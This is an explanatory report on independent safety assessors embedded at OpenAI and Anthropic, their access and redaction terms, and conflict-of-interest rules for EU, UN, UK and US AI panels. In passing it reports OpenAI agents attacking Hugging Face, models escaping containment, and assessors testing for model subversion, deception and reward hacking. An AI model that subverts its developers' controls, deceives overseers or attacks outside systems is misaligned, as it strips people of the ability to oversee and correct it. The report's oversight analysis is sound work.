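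In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He wrote that Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. On 12 September Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

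That is a strong promise, because employees can read the internal chat, ask a colleague what went wrong last week and follow a hunch without filing a request. Ten days later OpenAI published a more controlled version of the idea, summarised in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would examine safety claims, which are specific, testable assertions about a model, and safety cases, which combine those claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. OpenAI said assessors should also be able to find risks it had missed, but assessors who start with the company's claims are starting from its view of what needs checking.

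OpenAI then announced the pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that the company presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord's signatories had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found the claim about the Accord plausible, but said the pilot fell short of what Altman had promised.

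### What the four will do at OpenAI

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, where a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for instance by tampering with the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In the first stage, Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. It can also talk to some OpenAI researchers. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

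METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample checkpoints and read what the model did in training and testing. The two have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

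Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If that is right, Goodfire does not badly need OpenAI's favour, but it also knows roughly what OpenAI might pay for it one day. None of this makes the work less useful. But it would be a problem if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's findings as independent scrutiny, since the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedding rule out evaluators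 with other significant commercial business at the lab.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face and others. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

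Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR's next publications show how much the terms can vary. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They had begun the work before the new arrangement and had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers adjusted some wording after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

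The harder test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, given Christiano's argument about security that improvements in training methods are especially easy to steal. But it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence it covers.

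METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that. Still, it is harder for readers to judge who was right than to see that the two disagreed.

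### Money, staff and the next contract

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in enough detail to work through them.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. This avoids the conflict that arises when a company pays its own examiner, but Transluce still has an interest in gaining further access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment, using broader and deeper access, and have not settled the details. The pilot runs for six weeks, from early December to mid-January, so Transluce may well be writing up its findings while it negotiates for that access.

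An evaluator's standing depends on seeing what others cannot, and only the lab can provide that access. Even an unpaid assessor therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. There is no evidence that this has influenced Transluce, which announced the planned follow-up assessment itself. OpenAI could weaken the incentive by committing to the terms of that assessment before it reads the first report.

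OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who will work on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, because no lab would show an unreleased model to somebody with a stake in a rival. But a lab has little reason to look for the conflict that should worry outsiders most, an assessor who is too close to the lab. Somebody hoping for a job at OpenAI could pass a check that a harsh critic might fail. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. It could also report how many employees OpenAI approved and declined, even if it doesn't name them.

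OpenAI's protocols for the pilot deal with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods together. A cooling-off period, meaning a required gap between assessing a lab and working for one, can stop an assessor from going easy on a lab in the hope of working there, or from taking the lab's secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods among the protections for a developer's intellectual property, next to vetting and limits on what evaluators may take off site. A rule written only to protect OpenAI's secrets might keep an assessor out of Anthropic for a year but let them join OpenAI immediately. To protect the report's credibility, the rule would need to restrict the move to OpenAI. However, people who can judge a frontier training run have few employers to choose from, and some of the best would refuse to be assessors if it kept them from working at the labs for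 long.

### Delays, redactions and unreleased models

The protocols also provide for what OpenAI calls responsible disclosure periods. The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the owner time to fix it before making it public. A delay makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system, which an attacker or a misbehaving agent could exploit, but much less sense for other findings. If an assessor discovers that training has been rewarding a model for deception, publishing that would not help anyone exploit a flaw, and a delay might last until after OpenAI releases the model. An assessor could at least publish the date the lab received the draft, so that readers can see how long publication was delayed.

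Redaction rights differ more than the labs' general language about them would suggest:

| Assessment | What the lab may remove or ask to remove | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review at Anthropic | Any part, with a veto over publication | Reported that Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
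| Anthropic's terms of 15 October for METR | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether each redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

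Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but its agreement lets OpenAI "request" redactions. These requests evidently carry more force than the word suggests, since Transluce lists redactions among the disagreements it can appeal and warns that redactions could keep it from sharing the full evidence for its claims.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumors out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that is seldom written down, such as an engineer's remark that nobody reads the alerts. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which puts some pressure on OpenAI to attest.

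The heaviest restriction on Transluce is probably that it may not publish any results about internal-only models, although its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Its public report will therefore cover only models already on the market. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on internal models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued in September that some of the worst risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release.

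If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations work well on released models but badly on the internal one, and could not publish the internal results, its public report could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about OpenAI. Transluce can say that restrictions affected its conclusions, but if it says so only when the hidden results are bad, readers can infer those results, and OpenAI would have grounds to object. It is safer to put the same prominent warning in every report, whatever the internal results.

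The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce disputes a decision about access or redactions, it must first go to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate the dispute to executives and the committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee can halt a release, so the full findings will at least reach people who can act on them, but the public will not learn what they did about a bad result.

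### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work a "meta-transparency" right. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this right as essential to the pilot. An assessor that cannot publish the evidence can then publish an account of what is missing, so that readers know how far to trust the rest. METR did this in November with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to hide.

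Such accounts are easier to compare if everyone answers the same questions. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. With a common standard, readers can more easily notice when an assessor leaves out something others disclosed, such as how much the lab could redact. But it is still the evaluators' own standard, and Bak-Coleman's complaint that its conflict rule covers only current employment applies here too. Transluce also refers readers to its own Independence and Transparency Policy for how it protects its independence. Contracts change from lab to lab and from year to year, so a standing policy gives outsiders a fixed reference for judging each new one. This matters for Transluce because it expects to return to OpenAI within months.

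How much outside assessment can achieve depends on the kind of judgement an assessor is making. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk and was writing in a personal capacity, questioned the vocabulary of auditing. She argued that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that somebody can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. In her view, the evidence itself therefore needs to be public, because safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgements.

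The November assessment supports her view. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. Two competent assessors could disagree about evidence that ambiguous. Knowing that a lab removed most of it gives readers reason to be cautious but doesn't help them decide which assessor to believe. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least quarterly. They would give developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and would have evaluators say whether each report's redactions are material. That seems about right as a minimum, but it might not change much in a case like this one, where the sensitive evidence and the informative evidence were largely the same.

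### The critics and the assessors

The best-known complaint about OpenAI's pilot is that it does not resemble employment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors at Apollo, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits matter because an assessor who can only ask for documents must already know which ones to ask for, whereas colleagues, in Von Arx's words, "help you find your blind spots."

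OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. This may still fall short of employee-like access.

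The assessors mostly agree with the critics about the facts. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and defended the pilot as a first step. In September, before entering the pilot, Apollo had publicly argued that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access. The pilot did not meet that standard, and by early December Apollo was saying so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training."

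Apollo set out to test four claims. Part of one model's training might show whether that training rewarded subversion, but it can hardly show that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo would reach a definitive result. If Apollo finds nothing alarming in the small area it could search, journalists could wrongly report that it cleared OpenAI.

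Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable investigations, but he also worried that the company was backing away from a stronger commitment. He reported that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo could have kept its standards intact by refusing the terms, but it would have learned less about OpenAI. Accepting them lent OpenAI credibility. That tradeoff is defensible because Apollo has the right to complain in public, which it used within three weeks of the announcement.

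Gyges (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank that dislikes their report cannot make them leave. METR's ability to publish has some value, but only as long as Anthropic lets it see things worth publishing.

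### The dismissed researchers

Between Altman's pledge and the pilot, three researchers left OpenAI in circumstances that could affect whether its employees will talk to assessors. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported on 1 October that the company said it had parted ways with them for violating its protocols for handling sensitive information. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a report from The Wall Street Journal, whose sources said that OpenAI had fired the three, all from its safety team, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

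Nobody can judge this accusation fairly without the researchers' own account of what they shared, with whom and why. A lab that holds dangerous technology cannot let each employee decide what to share outside the company, even with well-meaning people. The safety staff may also have gone outside because their efforts inside the lab had failed. The employer's description of a broken protocol fits both explanations, which would call for very different responses.

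Whatever happened, OpenAI employees who notice something wrong during the pilot may now hesitate to tell Apollo, because colleagues recently lost their jobs over information that allegedly reached a safety organisation. If an employee is not on Apollo's approved list, OpenAI will learn of any attempt to talk before the conversation can happen. Speaking to an assessor takes much less courage at Anthropic, which encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. OpenAI can keep its approved lists and still get franker conversations if employees can be sure that speaking to an assessor within the rules will never count against them.

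### METR, Christiano and the committee

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Christiano now sits on the committee to which Transluce can appeal. If METR's agreement with OpenAI also allows appeals to that committee, he could help decide a dispute between OpenAI and METR.

This could bias him in either direction. He might side with METR out of loyalty or respect for its work. In a dispute over a redaction, that would probably let the public see more, but OpenAI's managers would still have a fair complaint. Or he might lean against METR to avoid looking partial, which would be unfair to METR. There is no public evidence that he has done either. He could deal with the conflict by disclosing the link whenever METR's work comes before the committee and staying out of METR's appeals.

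That recusal would leave Zico Kolter as the only machine learning researcher hearing the appeal, and his company, Gray Swan, does the same kind of work as the organisation whose access he would be ruling on. If he stepped aside too, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would decide. They would be a poor panel for judging a technical test but might be a good one for a dispute about secrecy, where the question is whether publication would do real harm. Nakasone, a retired general, and Seligman, a lawyer, have presumably thought about that before. The committee could take written technical advice from Christiano and Kolter and let the other three vote.

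In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that if METR had to meet the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Under those rules, for example, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

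The comparison is a little unfair, because accountancy has many thousands of qualified people, while few people are qualified to study dangerous AI behaviour and most of them have met each other. Barring everyone with a friend at a lab would leave the work to people who understand it less well. But readers learn little from a general statement that "some staff" have ties. METR could instead apply the rule to individuals, keeping people with close personal ties to a lab off the team that assesses it, and say in each report that it has done so.

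Apollo's closest tie to OpenAI is their joint work on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion. If OpenAI has adopted anything from the earlier research, Apollo would partly be reviewing its own work. But that research is also how Apollo's researchers know where to look. Apollo could have people who took part in the joint research explain the methods while others judge the results.

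All these organisations also publish their own research, and embedding creates a problem that ordinary outside testing mostly avoids. Someone at METR who has read the evidence that Anthropic redacted cannot forget it when writing about how fast AI is improving. If the author writes with more alarm than the public data seem to warrant, readers may take that as a hint about what the author saw inside the lab, much as they did with Christiano's remarks on security. The author could name the labs where they have worked as an assessor and state that the argument uses only public evidence. Readers could then check the argument against that evidence and discount whatever it does not support.

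## Government and UN panels on AI

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors in voluntarily and can end their access. A panel that a government sets up by law depends less on the labs' goodwill, but it still has to find people who understand frontier models, and many of them publish on the companies they would be judging. The European Union has written detailed rules for such people, while the United Nations has left its panel to decide most of its own rules. Britain negotiated terms with a single investor. The American testing centre has the opposite problem, because it has stopped publishing its research.

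### Who may sit on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a majority of the panel can send the office a formal alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation or new obligations for its developer. A third of the members can authorise a request for a company's documents, though the office may refuse it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how members contributed questions about models that had escaped containment, which the office put to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

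The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which is binding law, sets the membership rules. Experts serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Under Article 10, they may not be employed by an AI provider or "in a contractual relationship" with one during their term, where this could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left out the condition about independence and started the ban on the day a candidate applies. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with a provider. The regulation's wording is more sensible, but it leaves officials to decide which contracts could affect independence.

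Applicants must declare most other ties on a form that also covers their spouses, children and parents:

| Tie or activity | Treatment under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| Current job with an AI provider | Ban |
| Current contract with an AI provider | Ban, if it could affect independence |
| Past job or consultancy in the field | Declaration, if within five years |
| Research grant to the expert or their institution | Declaration, if within five years |
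| Shares in an AI company | Declaration, above a set value or 5% of votes |
| Testimony for an organisation, or a post that involved defending an opinion | Declaration, if within five years |
| The expert's own papers, forecasts and commentary | No specific rule |

Commission officials decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict, including one that others might reasonably perceive. If it does, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting or votes.

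A grant from a lab does not necessarily keep an academic off the panel. If the grant has ended, or the lab's agreement is with the university, the academic has to declare it and wait for a decision. A current agreement that the academic signed personally could fall under the ban on contracts. But who signed the agreement seems a poor guide to the lab's influence. A professor whose whole research group depends on a lab's money has more reason to please the lab than one who has a small personal contract with it.

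The regulation has no cooling-off period, so Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, could apply the following summer. He is now a member. The ban also does not clearly cover contracts that an expert's organisation has signed. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess part of OpenAI's training. On a plain reading, Apollo's agreement does not count as his own contract.

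Hobbhahn can help the panel decide what to ask OpenAI, but he should not help judge the answers while Apollo is working with OpenAI. The regulation allows his role to be limited in this way, since the European Commission must consider possible conflicts before it assigns anyone to a task. Members must also update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders can check whether they list new work at a lab.

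### What panel members may publish

Article 13 forbids members to reveal confidential information from their panel work, but the regulation does not otherwise restrict what they publish independently. If a company hands over documents at the panel's request, only the member leading that task and the contributors may see them, for a limited time. The leading member must first promise to use them solely for the stated purpose. An academic on the panel may therefore publish a paper criticising OpenAI, forecast a catastrophe or call for a halt to some kind of training at any time, as long as none of it draws on confidential material.

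Article 68 of the AI Act also requires members to do their panel work impartially and objectively, and to take instructions from nobody. It sets no test for when a published position makes someone partial. The declaration form covers testimony on behalf of an organisation, but not an ordinary journal article or blog post. Yet the Commission told applicants, in the privacy notice attached to the call, that it might check their publications for conflicts of interest. Officials may therefore weigh an applicant's opinions without having explained which would be disqualifying. The panel could settle this for its own members, because it adopts its own rules of procedure, with the secretariat's agreement, and must review them at least every two years.

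Yoshua Bengio's two roles show how a conflict of interest might arise. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN's. On 21 September 2026, the UN panel released a brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the UN's press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". Within weeks, the EU panel was helping to question OpenAI about incidents of this kind.

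Having a view doesn't prevent someone from asking good questions, and may help. A vote on a formal alert about OpenAI would be more delicate, because Bengio had already led a published assessment of the events he would be judging. An alert needs 31 of the 60 votes, so his abstention would rarely change the result. He could still explain the UN panel's findings to the other voters beforehand.

### Managing conflicts or eliminating them

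The Commission took applications between June and September 2025 and appointed all 60 experts on 1 June 2026. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience. At least four-fifths of the members had to come from the EU or the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of those countries. Most work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as chair. According to the University of Cambridge, four other members work or have worked at the centre.

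The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, had asked for a panel whose members had no conflicts of interest. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL's letter to the Commission, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They thought this funding was so widespread that it would be impossible to manage members' conflicts. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

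Shrishak and Ryan also argued that if the panel is not objectively impartial, AI companies will challenge decisions that rely on its advice, and will win. They cited a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a pharmaceutical case that March. They did not expect a shortage of candidates, because the Commission and national governments already fund the best academics. They said experts with conflicts could join the advisory forum, a separate body through which industry, civil society and academia advise on the Act.

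The usual reply is that few experts are wholly free of industry ties, and the letter contains good evidence for this. Shrishak and Ryan quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief antitrust lawyer, who had found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" across many fields. They meant this as a warning about capture, but if Kanter was right, the Commission would have had difficulty finding 60 neutral experts, especially among people who had tested frontier models.

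The legal argument is stronger. A company that loses a case will look for one compromised expert, however good the other 59 are. Under the regulation, the Commission appoints a lead member and two contributors for a task, and with 60 experts to choose from, it should usually be able to find three with no ties to the company concerned. That removes the conflict from the task, as Michaels wanted, while keeping the conflicted expert on the panel. An alert is harder to protect because the whole panel votes on it, so members with ties to the company would have to abstain.

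The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the AI Office's proposal to score the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators who test companies' models. The office wants these evaluators to be free of a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Scoring suits a field in which almost everyone has some tie to a lab, because it can distinguish a small, old grant from a large, current one. But a highly qualified evaluator could also offset a serious conflict of interest with high marks for qualifications, unless the office sets a minimum score for independence.

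### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. The panel summarises research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI in annual reports and shorter briefs. It has no power over companies, so it has influence only if governments trust it.

Employees of AI companies may serve on the UN panel. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* named two members from such firms, Joelle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Neither could sit on the EU panel while in those jobs. The difference is reasonable up to a point, because the UN panel reviews published research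 and does not help enforce a law against its members' employers. But readers of its reports should be able to find out who worked on the passages about Google or Microsoft.

The panel's disclosure rules are weaker too. In a June 2025 draft resolution, the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose all actual, potential and perceived conflicts, whether financial, professional or personal. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, members will disclose their conflicts under the version adopted that August. Disclosing conflicts to the UN does not make them public, however, and the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests.

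In July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique of the UN panel, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). A central complaint was that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but objected that the panel expected people to trust its independence without showing how that independence was secured.

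Some of the problems Tucker and colleagues found would remain even if every member published a full declaration. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do. It also gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and these priorities resembled the research agendas of some of its best-known members. Researchers who have argued for years that a risk is neglected will probably rank it highly, even if nobody has paid them to. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt the members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, and to set out disagreements instead of noting only that "no member endorses every point".

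This is a good remedy for the bias that published positions can bring, because it excludes nobody. It would also help the panel defend its priorities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month, which makes the panel's attention to loss of control look well judged, but the panel could answer its critics better if it had given its reasons beforehand.

The rules are thin partly because governments could not agree on better ones. Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that they settled for a vague resolution out of political expediency. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore write its rules of procedure and then administer them. Bengio and his fellow co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, could end up applying their own rules to themselves. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a plenary of member states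 decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interests in different ways. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency keeps them in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish declarations in full, set up a standing committee and adopt rules on recusal.

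By September the lack of public declarations was hurting the panel. Four days after the brief on Hugging Face, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts". A link to a company's donor is usually weaker than a job at Google DeepMind, which the UN had announced. The brief also doesn't look like a favour to OpenAI, since its immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. But because the public learned of the ties from a newspaper just after the panel had passed judgement, even an innocent connection looks like something the panel meant to hide.

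### Ian Hogarth's terms

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Hogarth had invested in some of the companies the organisation would deal with. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out what he and the department's most senior official agreed about his interests.

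Four of Hogarth's investments fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also his stake in Faculty, which was outside the scope. The sales used the price from June 2023, when he took the job, not the price on the day of sale. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he started and £300,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. He therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in those shares from his first day in office. This arrangement works well for private companies, whose shares can take months to sell, but it can require an investor to give up large gains. Anthropic's value has grown enormously since 2023, and not everyone with a stake like Hogarth's would accept such terms for a government post.

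Hogarth handled his shareholding in Stability AI differently, arranging to make no personal gain from it. The department's register does not show how he did this, so the public has to take it on trust.

He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to take no part in government procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information from the institute with his outside interests.

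That last promise is the hardest to keep or to check. Suppose the institute tests an unreleased model that can do most of what a small software company does, and Plural is considering investing in that company. Hogarth may take part in the decision because the company is outside the institute's scope. He can keep the test results to himself, but he can't consider the investment as if he had never seen them. Although outsiders can confirm that he sold his shares, they have no way to confirm that he ignored the results.

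The agreement covers money and information but not opinions. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", so the government knew roughly what he thought when it chose him. Britain was stricter about shares than the EU, whose panel members may be able to keep theirs after declaring them. The stricter rule makes sense because Hogarth chaired the institute, whereas each member of the EU panel is one of 60.

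### The American testing centre

The US centre where Christiano agreed to recuse himself from model evaluations is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Congress had started asking why in August. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

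The government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. This turnover might explain some of the silence, since a small office that keeps losing people may struggle to finish reports. It would not explain a decision to withhold finished work. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre.

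Some people see advantages in the new arrangement, because the centre's staff may get more attention and money if they are closer to the president, and a worrying test result is of little use if nobody in power reads it. But the staff could brief the White House and still publish. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. If they did, a lab could benefit without paying or hiring anyone at the centre. Rules against industry ties would not prevent this, because the pressure would come from the government.

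The UN panel also faces political pressure. When the General Assembly appointed its members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent" way, Inquirer reported.

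A duty to publish offers some protection. In the EU, the secretariat must release the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is worryingly broad, and formal alerts aren't on the list of what the secretariat must publish. CAISSI could adopt a stricter rule, publishing every evaluation by a fixed date and giving the reason for anything it removes.

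Members of the EU panel can also keep publishing their own analysis. If Ó hÉigeartaigh or Bengio thought the Commission was ignoring a danger, either could say so under his own name, using public evidence. Publishing can give overseers a position to defend, but it also gives the public another source when a government stops sharing information. The people who told the Associated Press about CAISSI's new arrangement had already left government but still asked for anonymity to protect the staff who remained.

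## FDA advisory committees: waivers for financial ties

The EU's scientific panel has existed only since June 2026, so nobody can yet measure the benefits or drawbacks of its conflict rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record, with more than 30 advisory committees of outside experts. Congress requires it to count the experts it loses to conflicts of interest and those it admits despite them. Researchers have also compared thousands of committee votes with the voters' financial ties.

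A committee usually meets in public to discuss a drug, vaccine or medical device. The manufacturer and the FDA's staff present evidence, members of the public can speak, and the committee may then vote on a question such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA makes the final decision and sometimes goes against the vote. Most members are physicians and scientists, joined by a consumer representative and usually a patient representative.

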